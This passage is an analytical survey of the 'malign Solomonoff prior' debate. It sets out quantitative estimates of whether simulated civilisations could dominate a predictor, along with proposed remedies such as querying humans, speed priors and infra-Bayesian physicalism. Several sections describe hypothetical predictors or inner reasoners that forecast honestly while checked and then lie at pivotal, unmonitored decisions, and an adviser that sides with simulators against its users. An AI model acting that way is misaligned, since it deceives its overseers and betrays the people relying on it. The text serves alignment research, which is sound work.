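Cohen thought there was an even chance that an hour of careful work would leave each estimate within its range. The totals of the ranges are simple sums, so they are only a rough guide. Cohen also left out an unknown number of bits for getting past the most trivial programs, which is the same for the civilisation and the rival.

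The rival in the last row is Cohen's program that searches for important data streams, with no civilisation in charge of its output, rather than the ordinary explanation. Neither total includes the bits that single out our camera, which are the same for both. On the later figures, the rival has a 46-bit advantage over a civilisation that only imitates, and a 51-bit advantage, or about two quadrillion to one, over one that goes on to mislead. If Cohen is right, the predictor will mostly rely on a program that reports real data from real sensors and has no goal that false data would serve.

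A rival of this kind also limits what a civilisation can gain from selective imitation. In the example with 1,024 streams, an honest program that needed only 3 bits to pick out the four important ones would explain each in 5 bits. The ordinary explanation would lose to it by 5 bits, and so would any civilisation that needed 8 bits. Cohen could therefore concede that a civilisation might beat the plain program for our world and our camera, and still expect the predictions to be accurate.

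Christiano thought the comparison favoured the civilisations. In the original post, he put their combined weight above one in a million or one in a billion, once the prior does anything interesting. That is 20 to 30 bits, no more than Cohen's figure for the rival, and Christiano concluded that any competitor would need to be at least as simple. The civilisations would also tend to keep their weight as data came in. If they imitate important streams as often as those streams occur, no other forecasting rule can score better on average across all important uses of the prior. But Cohen's rival would draw from the same streams, so this argument does not distinguish between them.

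Christiano's main objection concerned the 30 bits. The rival has to recognise people who are using a particular prior, so it must describe that prior in its own terms. Christiano expected this description to take far more bits than a simple world, because even a short interpreter for a programming language is much longer than the simplest universes written in that language. Cohen replied that the same difficulty applies to civilisations. Any world that can support an advanced civilisation must also support computation, so worlds in which a suitable computation organises itself should be at least as common as worlds in which life does.

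Christiano also proposed replacing the first three rows with a single search through many worlds for a pattern that a civilisation could easily make. Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and allowed a difference of 8 to 15 bits between this search and the search for important data. If all of that difference favours the civilisation, its search takes 15 to 22 bits. Adding the 20 bits for the two decisions brings the total to between 35 and 42, and a gap of 51 bits shrinks to between 5 and 12. Christiano had also suggested that the search could look for something that rarely appears unless a civilisation is trying to be noticed. If that removed all 15 bits for the decision to imitate, the civilisation would lead by 3 to 10 bits. Small changes in wording therefore move the result from two quadrillion to one against the civilisations to as much as a thousand to one in their favour. Neither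 Cohen nor Christiano wrote out a program that would settle the question.

### A planet and its copies

A civilisation may not need a special channel. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes Wei Dai's comparison between a real planet, Predictoria, and copies of it built by another civilisation, Adversaria. The two universes follow the same deterministic laws but start in different states. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden machines that can interfere with crucial events.

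| Part of the program | Real planet | One of the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | The same | The same |
| Starting state | Predictoria's universe | Adversaria's universe |
| Pointer | To the planet | To one reconstruction |

If the starting states and pointers have similar lengths, each copy has about as much weight as the real planet, so the trillion copies together outweigh it by a trillion to one, or 40 bits. The program doesn't have to describe the simulations or the hidden machines, because they develop from the starting state under the same laws. Since the program reads a copy of the camera, Adversaria also avoids the 25 to 40 bits that Cohen added for guessing a channel. Matolcsi goes further in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, arguing that the universal prior itself contributes little to the problem, and that a large number of simulators can mislead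 any reasoner who believes in them.

Wei Dai adds the condition that civilisations like Adversaria must not have much less combined weight than civilisations like Predictoria, so civilisations that reach our stage of development must fairly often go on to run such simulations. If only one in a thousand does, the advantage falls from 40 bits to 30.

The length of the pointers could matter more. If each universe has 2^200 places of the right size, and a program picks one by its number on a list, every pointer takes 200 bits and the copies together outweigh the real planet because there are more of them. But if a program could find the real planet in 150 bits, by searching for the first place with some rare feature, the real planet would outweigh all the copies together, unless a similar search could find one of them just as easily.

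Wyeth added that a program for a copy must also determine when Adversaria interferes. Until it does, the copy and the real planet produce identical data. The remaining question was whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to specify than a pointer to our particular planet and predictor. Wyeth thought this unclear, but doubted that the pointer could take many more. Intelligent life pervades Adversaria's universe, so its laws make it easy to specify what intelligence is. A program could use this definition to search our world for intelligent beings and read their sensors itself. Wyeth concluded that Adversaria would not greatly outweigh the alternatives at the outset.

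### Counting civilisations and users

The reviewer who asked for numerical estimates wanted to know how many programs shorter than some length m contain worlds with civilisations, and, in programs shorter than some length n, how many people use the universal prior to make decisions. The reviewer compared the problem to fitting pigeons into holes and said it is hard to do in words. A civilisation has a fixed amount of weight to divide among the users it imitates, so each receives less when there are more of them.

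Suppose that all the civilisations that imitate important data have a combined weight of 2^(−50), and that each user's data have an ordinary explanation of 200 bits. With 2^170 users, the civilisations can give each user's data a weight of only 2^(−220), so the ordinary explanation outweighs them by 20 bits. With 2^120 users, the weight for each user's data is 2^(−170), and the civilisations outweigh the ordinary explanation by 30 bits. In the earlier formula, Z is 2^(−30) in the first case and 2^(−80) in the second.

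Apart from guesses like Cohen's and Xu's, no one has estimated the number of civilisations or the number of users. The two numbers may also be related. The reviewer noted that users and civilisations might live in the same programs, because anyone who uses something close to the universal prior needs an enormous amount of computing power. If the worlds with the most civilisations also have the most users, a higher count of one would mean a higher count of the other, and the balance between them might hardly change. The reviewer did not think Christiano's argument held up, but no count supports that view either.

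### What more data can do

Whatever the initial weights, the universal prior's total error is limited. Under log loss, a standard way to score forecasts, a predictor that gives probability p to something that then happens loses −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is one half. Because the probabilities multiply, the losses over a whole sequence x add up to −log₂ M(x). If a program of K bits prints x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−K), so the total loss is at most K bits, however long the sequence is.

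Most real data include chance events, which even the best predictor can't foresee. Suppose the data x come from a computable probability law μ whose description takes K bits. Then the universal prior M gives x a probability M(x) of at least about 2^(−K) × μ(x), and M's total loss is at most about K bits more than that of a predictor that uses μ. For data from a camera, K is roughly the length of the ordinary explanation without the noise.

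| Probability given to what really happened | Loss from one such error | Errors of this size that a 500-bit limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 500 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 bits | 50 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 20 bits | 25 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 30 bits | 16 |

Suppose, then, that the civilisation outweighs the ordinary explanation by a thousand to one and prints a false bit. The predictor gives the true bit a probability of 1/1,001 and incurs a log loss of about 10 bits, but the error eliminates the civilisation's program and the ordinary explanation regains all the weight. The limit restricts how many errors of a given size the predictor can make, but not when they occur or how much harm each one does. Twenty-five errors in a lifetime of forecasts would normally be an excellent record, but a single error could do great harm if it concerned which AI system to switch on.

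The limit also weakens Wei Dai's conclusion that Predictoria should constantly expect departures from its normal physics. Wei Dai reasoned that Adversaria can stop a simulation soon after interfering and use the freed computing power for a new one, so the combined weight of the copies need not fall over time. But if Predictoria is real and never sees a departure, the probabilities it gives to departures can add up to no more than about 0.69 × K over its whole history. With K at 1,000 bits and one forecast per second, the average probability over the first year could be at most about one in 45,000. Spreading the interference over many different moments also reduces the weight the copies lose together, because at any given moment nearly all of them predict that nothing unusual will happen.

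John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used guarantees of this kind to argue in a review of Xu's post that the civilisations would have to lose their influence if people gave the predictor enough data before using it. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so a civilisation that wants to keep its weight must keep predicting correctly and can't pursue anything else. But nobody could know how much data was enough, because the relevant constant is uncomputable. The guarantee also covers only the exact prior, and Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations don't always converge.

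Wentworth then explained that the guarantee can fail because it applies only to computable worlds, and a world that contains a universal predictor and reacts to its forecasts isn't computable. Someone could copy the predictor, use the copy to find out what the original will forecast, and arrange for the opposite to happen, so that the original is wrong every time. AIXI has a similar problem because its actions affect its later data, and so does any forecaster whose forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Wentworth concluded that the danger comes from the prior's surroundings as much as from the prior, and expected it to disappear once researchers had a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict.

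Christiano answered that civilisations can still do harm if the predictor's users get no feedback on some important decisions and the civilisations can recognise which ones. They would give false predictions only for those decisions. No amount of earlier data would prevent this, because a civilisation that has imitated the camera perfectly for a century has lost no weight relative to the ordinary explanation. Christiano agreed that the problem would be unimportant if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a disaster. But he did not see how a better theory of embedded predictors would remove it, since a predictor with a reflective oracle appears to have the same problem.

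Wentworth accepted that feedback was closer to the central issue, but understood it as information about which decision is right. He thought people could supply this in advance by training the predictor on examples of every kind of decision that a civilisation might recognise. Christiano replied that people would also have to find the relevant examples, and might learn that they had missed one only when the predictor failed catastrophically. Readers of Wyeth's post had a similar disagreement about a computable predictor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. One reader relied on the limit on the predictor's total error. Another objected that a program with its own goals could wait for any length of time before making a single false prediction, or predict falsely only about options that nobody was likely to choose, so that no outcome would ever expose it.

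Wyeth argues that pivotal moments become rarer, but this offers very little protection over time. Picking out an arbitrary day takes about 12 bits after ten years of records and about 22 bits after ten thousand, so the extra 9,990 years reduce the weight on interference today by only a factor of a thousand. A day with a short description, such as the day someone first runs a new kind of machine, would keep more of its weight.

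Christiano conceded in the same discussion that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is far weaker than the agents it reasons about, a situation its designers should want to avoid anyway. Charlie Steiner took a similar position in his 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Both views could be correct even if the civilisations have most of the weight under the exact prior.

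### Asking for help when explanations disagree

A predictor may be safe even if the civilisations outweigh the ordinary explanation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and asks the human to act whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the same work, Cohen presents this as a way to avoid predictions that a hidden agent may have corrupted.

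The learner gives each model of the demonstrator a weight, which it updates as it watches. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it, and otherwise asks the human. Suppose it keeps three models, which assign probabilities of 95%, 90% and 20% to braking and the remainder to accelerating. The learner then brakes 20% of the time, accelerates 5% of the time and asks the human the other 75%. The third model makes the learner ask more often without making it more likely to accelerate, and the same would be true of any single model that favoured accelerating when the others didn't.

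Cohen and colleagues proved that if the true model has a starting weight of w, the probability that it always stays among the leading models is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is 99.9%. While the true model is among them, the learner never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. Events that would be very unlikely if the human were acting therefore stay unlikely, though the limit on their probability is looser. The learner also queries the human less and less often over time.

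In a simulated test, the learner took over restaurant recommendations for three demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the human agent. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, or in roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit.

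The guarantees are much weaker when w is very small. The proof limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking to α^(−3) × (24/w + 12) times the number of possible actions. With two actions and the values above, this limit is about 5 × 10^34, so the learner could ask at every step for longer than the universe has existed without exceeding it. By comparison, an ordinary Bayesian predictor with the same w has a total error of at most about 20 bits. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible.

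Using the method against civilisations requires knowing roughly how far the ordinary explanation is behind them. If the civilisations lead by 40 bits, α has to be below one in a trillion, which makes α^(−3) at least 10^36. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, one participant noted that such methods stop working once hostile hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the ordinary explanation has to be within about 30 bits of them. Training the learner on many human decisions first can raise the true model's weight, but this works badly when the rival models match the true one almost everywhere and each departs from it at a different moment, as civilisations waiting for the right time to lie would.

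The proof also assumes that the true model is among those the learner considers, which Cohen and colleagues say is often unrealistic. In a separate paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six arguments that they might. Imitation has the advantage that a human can always show the learner what a human would do. Nobody can show a predictor what a camera will record tomorrow, so a predictor that is uncertain about its forecast can only withhold it and wait for the data.

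## How the answer changes with a different prior

The estimates so far assume a universal prior with a fairly ordinary reference machine. A predictor could instead use a stranger machine, penalise slow programs, describe the world without taking any observer's point of view, or not use a universal prior. These changes affect how much weight civilisations have, how easily they can reach the output, and whose values have the most influence.

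### The reference machine

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. The constant is the length of an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V turns it into a program for U. For the same reason, U's universal prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that V's does.

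A constant of a few hundred bits is negligible next to a program of a billion bits, but the comparison between a civilisation and the ordinary explanation may depend on tens or hundreds of bits. By Xu's figures, the Game of Life takes 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Suppose that a civilisation also needs 64 bits for its starting pattern, 16 for the reading rule and 20 for its decisions to make the attempt and to mislead, but saves 400 bits in either language by imitating only important data (the anthropic update).

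| | Compact language | Longer language |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 48 bits | 768 bits |
| Pattern, reading rule and decisions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Saving from the anthropic update | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Result | Civilisation ahead by 252 bits | Ordinary explanation ahead by 468 bits |

Choosing an artificial universal machine can fix the answer in advance. For example, a machine could simulate our world and read our camera if the first input bit is 0, and otherwise run the rest of the input as a normal program. The ordinary explanation of the camera's data would then be one bit long, and no simulated civilisation could outweigh it. But whoever built this machine would already need a complete physics and a way of finding the camera. Someone else could build a machine on which a 0 starts a simulation of a hostile civilisation.

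Sterkenburg explains why the theorem does little to limit the effect of the choice of machine. For any two fixed machines, the difference in description length per bit of data shrinks to zero as the data grows, but for fixed data, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. The question about civilisations concerns a particular predictor with a particular record, so the choice of machine can decide the answer.

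The choice of machine affects all three factors. A machine with special instructions for grids gives more weight to worlds like the Game of Life, while one with instructions for particles and three-dimensional space gives more weight to worlds like ours, whose inhabitants may have more familiar values. Instructions for recognising patterns could shorten the rule that finds a camera, but they could also shorten the rule that finds a civilisation's signal.

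### Whether more data removes the dependence

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the predictions of different machines almost certainly converge as data accumulate. Convergence takes an unknown amount of time, and a civilisation that imitates the camera perfectly in the meantime keeps any advantage the machine gave it.

Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior face a dilemma. They cite convergence when critics complain that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and computable approximations when critics complain that the prior can't be computed. But every computable approximation gives probability zero to some sequence that a computer could generate, and if two approximations exclude different sequences, nothing guarantees that they converge. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that at least one of the two must then give some probability to the pair moving towards complete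 disagreement as both are updated on the same data. Two engineers who approximated the prior differently might therefore disagree for ever about how probable a simulated civilisation is.

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter argues that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some suitably chosen machine, so the advice to approximate the prior rules out none of them. Sterkenburg also argues that the prior's guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every candidate some weight, not from preferring short programs, and that many other sets of weights would give the same guarantee. A designer could therefore give simple worlds with civilisations far less weight and keep the guarantee. If Sterkenburg is right, we can ask how much weight civilisations have under a particular chosen prior, but there is no single answer for "the universal prior".

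### Choosing the machine at random

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests choosing the machine based on very precise historical data. A civilisation without enough compute to simulate this history would not know which predictors used a machine that favoured its world. Xu notes that the method fails if some civilisations can simulate the history with little compute, or if civilisations in different worlds can coordinate.

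Even if both conditions hold, the protection is limited. Suppose each predictor picks one of a million machines, and a civilisation's world is simple on only one of them. The civilisation can ignore cases where a predictor picks another machine, because it would have little weight in them anyway. It then has to imitate every predictor that might have picked its machine, a million times as many as before, which reduces its advantage by about 20 bits. An advantage of 252 bits would therefore fall only to 232.

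The lottery might do more to discourage civilisations from trying, since only one in a million of their messages would reach a predictor that gave it much weight. It would also divide influence among more worlds, because different machines would favour civilisations with different values. If every predictor used the same machine, one simple world might dominate them all.

### Penalising slow programs

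Schmidhuber's speed prior reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version that is easy to compare with the universal prior:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x. A program that takes t steps loses log₂ t bits, so each doubling of the running time costs one bit. All the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Schmidhuber's original version has the same property but in effect counts the program's length twice.

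Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* offers a metaphysical reason for such a prior. If a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources wanted to compute every possible universe, it would choose the fastest method. Observers in those universes should therefore expect theirs to be quick to compute.

The speed prior is computable, though Filan and colleagues show that their version can take doubly exponential time to compute. It also has weaker guarantees. They prove that it predicts well if a computer can estimate the data's true probabilities reasonably quickly. Even for a fixed pattern that is quick to compute, their upper bound on the number of errors grows with the logarithm of the data's length.

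A world that has to run until life evolves gets a large penalty. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, estimated that all nervous systems in the history of animal life performed about 10^41 operations. Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that our universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. The last row of the table assumes one step per cell per tick.

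| What the program simulates | Steps | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every animal nervous system in Earth's history | 10^41 | 136 bits |
| The observable universe up to now | 10^120 | 399 bits |
| A Game of Life region 10^50 cells wide, for 10^50 ticks | 10^150 | 498 bits |

These penalties are far larger than Christiano's estimate for a whole world with a civilisation, but smaller than the 720-bit difference between the two languages for the Game of Life. More importantly, rare events now carry a large penalty. Simulating 10^100 times as many planets to make up for the rarity of life adds a penalty of 332 bits under the speed prior, but almost none under the universal prior.

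Late reading rules are penalised in the same way. "Start at tick 10^60" is a short instruction, but a world that has to run for that long loses at least 199 bits. Civilisations that arise early and close to a simple output channel therefore have the easiest access. This reduces the advantage of great patience and may favour the values of species that evolve quickly, though nobody has worked out what those values would be.

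The speed prior also penalises the ordinary explanation if that explanation simulates our whole universe, possibly even more heavily, because the best known methods for simulating quantum systems exactly on an ordinary computer take exponentially longer as the system grows. For 10^90 quantum bits, the penalty could be of the order of 10^90 bits. The speed prior would instead favour fast, approximate models of the camera's surroundings.

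Christiano pointed out that fast approximations of physics may be long, because they contain many shortcuts that scientists would have to discover. Suppose that the laws of physics take 500 bits and a fast approximation takes 5,000. A program that starts with the laws and works out the approximation needs 500 bits plus a penalty for the time it spends reasoning. For 10^41 steps the penalty is about 136 bits, which brings the total to about 636, so the prior strongly favours this program over one that contains the approximation from the start. But a program that can do science may contain reasoners with their own goals.

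Cohen replied that a program that only did science should be shorter than one that did science and later turned treacherous, and that evolving life would probably make a program much too slow. Christiano thought a time penalty would be reliable only if it was steep enough to exclude reasoning altogether.

Xu also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that a fast program can contain a slow search. Suppose a program has to classify a million pictures. It could search for a million steps and find a method that takes 100 steps per picture, for a total of 101 million steps. Or it could search for 50 million steps and find a method that takes 10 steps per picture, for a total of 60 million. The speed prior favours the longer search, which leaves more room for a process that pursues something other than good classification.

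### Why the simulators' hypothesis is shorter

Kosoy thinks the reading rule, or "bridge rule", is a more fundamental source of the problem than the choice of machine or the treatment of time. Physicists ignore this rule when they call a theory simple, but the universal prior counts it in full.

In Daniel Filan's interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives an example of how strange the results can be. Someone throws a towel over a camera and every pixel turns black. A predictor whose hypotheses refer to pixels might consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, which takes only slightly longer to describe than ordinary physics. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in the laws of nature singles out this camera.

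Simulators can shorten the reading rule, because they choose which camera to imitate and where to put its data. They might store the data in something like the spins of electrons, which are easy to describe in terms of their physics. If this makes the rule 100 bits shorter, the simulation becomes 2^100 times as probable.

Kosoy illustrates the point with a story about seven wizards who summon an extremely intelligent being, the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One soon understands the world's laws but cannot explain why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid. It would have an explanation if someone were simulating it to influence the Holy One's decisions. A milkmaid has much less reason to think anybody is simulating her, so the two can reach different conclusions about the same world.

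The scenario requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated from the agent's own viewpoint, and enough intelligence to work out what simulators would want. None of these depends on the details of the universal prior, so Kosoy expects speed priors and neural networks to have the same weakness.

One commenter on Xu's post could not imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument, and suggested that an AI system should stop and ask its supervisors when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that the argument might become convincing if it alone explained the precise values of physical constants. But a system that stopped at every small conflict would never act. If it tolerated small conflicts, it would side with the simulators, because it would assign them almost all the probability.

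### Hypotheses without a viewpoint

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 to remove the reading rule from hypotheses. "Infra-Bayesian" means the agent considers sets of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result, which lets it reason about worlds too complex for it to model exactly. "Physicalism" means each hypothesis describes a universe without taking any observer's point of view, along with the results of computations.

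The agent knows its own source code and checks whether the universe runs it. Here, a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what its program might do on seeing one, such as raising the left hand or the right. If the hypothesised universe would differ between these two cases, that universe runs the program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The agent uses the same test for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis loses weight because the agent's camera is hard to locate in its universe.

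Such a prior still includes worlds with civilisations, and each world's weight depends on its laws. But it removes the advantage of a simple output channel, which was more than 700 bits in the comparison between a cell and a hard drive. The number of copies also stops mattering. Kosoy sees no clear boundary between two computers that run the same program and one computer that does every calculation twice, so a universe that runs 80 identical copies of an agent counts the same as a universe that runs one. Adversaria's trillion copies of Predictoria would have no more weight than a single copy.

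Kosoy also conjectures, though nobody has proved it, that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree. If they did, an adviser could not conclude that it was in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, concluded that they were not. An agent with an ordinary prior might discover physicalism on its own, as one of its hypotheses, but Kosoy warns that this hypothesis would be another agent, possibly with different goals.

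Christiano accepts that physicalism removes one of the civilisations' advantages but does not think it solves the problem, because the civilisations would still benefit from concentrating on influential decisions. Kosoy asked what a hostile hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not. One possible answer is that a civilisation in a world with simpler laws might simulate ours, which would make its world a shorter explanation of everything we see. Kosoy claims only that the civilisations lose their astronomical advantage, not that they disappear.

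Christiano thinks a solution has to involve how the predictor makes decisions. It should choose actions by their expected value across all the worlds it cares about, and use induction only as a means to that end. Civilisations might still be the most likely explanation of its experiences, but they would not dominate what it considers valuable. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism already evaluates policies roughly this way.

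### Counting simulations instead of programs

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (2024) proposes a similar remedy without relying on a universal prior. In its example, an adviser recommends an unfair treaty with aliens because it counts simulations. Simulating only what the adviser observes, with no planets or people behind it, takes little compute, so there might be millions of simulated copies of each real decision. The simulators could live in a universe like ours, so questions about tiny Turing machines and their output channels are irrelevant.

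All three factors change. A civilisation needs plenty of computing power, but its physical laws can be as complicated as ours. Access is no obstacle, because simulators produce everything that a simulated adviser sees. A civilisation's values count in proportion to the number of simulations it runs, whether or not its world is simple. The adviser therefore sides with the aliens, whose values it judges to be more common than ours. Matolcsi adds that all simulators share an interest in having us hand power to an AI system that would estimate and serve their values.

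When the aliens take over a farmer's planet, the farmer protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an adviser. The adviser replies that the argument would be good if the farmer existed. Like the Holy One and the milkmaid, they disagree because the simulators are interested in only one of them, in this case the adviser.

Matolcsi's remedy of weighing decisions by their stakes also applies to everyday bets. Matolcsi believes that anyone thinking about simulations is probably in a short one that will soon end, but would not bet $100 on it. The money would be worthless if the simulation ended and useful if the world continued, so it makes sense to bet as if the world is real.

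Simulators might try to overcome this by offering enormous rewards in their own universe. If their universe is a million times larger than ours and they offer a thousandth of it, the reward is a thousand times what we could win here. Matolcsi answers that a real decision by inhabitants of such a universe would matter even more, so the best general policy is still to act as if the decision is real.

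### Weighting moments by description length

Counting real and simulated decisions doesn't work in an infinite universe, which may contain infinitely many of both. One response is to give each moment of experience a weight of 2^(−(u + m)), where u is the number of bits needed to specify its universe and m is the number needed to find the moment within it. This is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai suggested it in the late 1990s and later rejected it. Matolcsi points out that the universal prior does much the same when it weighs all the moments that match a predictor's data.

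Suppose that each ordinary place in a universe takes 200 bits to specify. A trillion simulations in such places would together have about as much weight as one moment that takes 160 bits to specify. But a single simulation beside a landmark that takes 50 bits to specify would have about 2^110 times their combined weight. Access to conspicuous places would therefore again matter more to a civilisation than computing power.

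Matolcsi finds it natural to favour simple universes but very strange to favour moments near landmarks. A friend of Matolcsi's who accepts the theory said that humanity must have benefited when it created the hottest object in the known universe, because experiences near that object became easier to specify. If the weights also determine how much an experience matters morally, weighing decisions by their stakes may offer less protection, because one conspicuous simulation could matter more than many ordinary lives. The answer again depends on the reference machine, and nobody knows whose experiences have the shortest descriptions on any given machine.

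### Neural networks and practical relevance

Nobody can run the universal prior, but neural network training has an implicit prior, because it favours some patterns over others. Christiano argues that this prior could also lead to catastrophic errors in new situations. A system with a poor prior may predict best by learning an inner reasoner with a better one, just as the shortest programs in Xu's awkward language work by running Python. If the inner reasoner has its own goals, it may predict well only while somebody can check its predictions. Christiano's preferred remedy is to give the system a prior so good that no inner reasoner could improve on it.

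The analogy with simulated civilisations is loose. A network performs far fewer than 10^41 operations per answer, so it cannot evolve a civilisation while computing an answer. The reasoner that worries Christiano would come from training, which would also shape its values. It could easily reach the network's output because it would be part of the network.

There is some evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues gave small networks random settings and found that functions became exponentially rarer as their complexity increased. They estimated complexity with a method based on a common compression algorithm, which looks for repeated passages. Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful or even meaningful to treat this bias as a version of Solomonoff's prior. The difference between the two matters for simulated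 civilisations because a short program can simulate a world whose output contains few repeated passages. That output would count as complex under the compression-based method, so a bias towards simplicity in that sense would give the simulated world no special weight.

Kosoy considers the danger real for any sufficiently powerful AI system whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Such a system could use a general theory to infer what simulators would do, without having to simulate a civilisation. Kosoy argues that it would be risky to rely on the system being too weak to develop the theory.

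Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor wastes its resources if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. Even if it only reasons about smarter agents, it would do better to learn what they know and apply it directly. Xu allows that the argument may be irrelevant in the real world because the universal prior is so hard to compute. Matolcsi also thinks it probably does not matter in practice, at least for some time, because there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful adviser is hard to build and why basing decisions on its predictions is dangerous.
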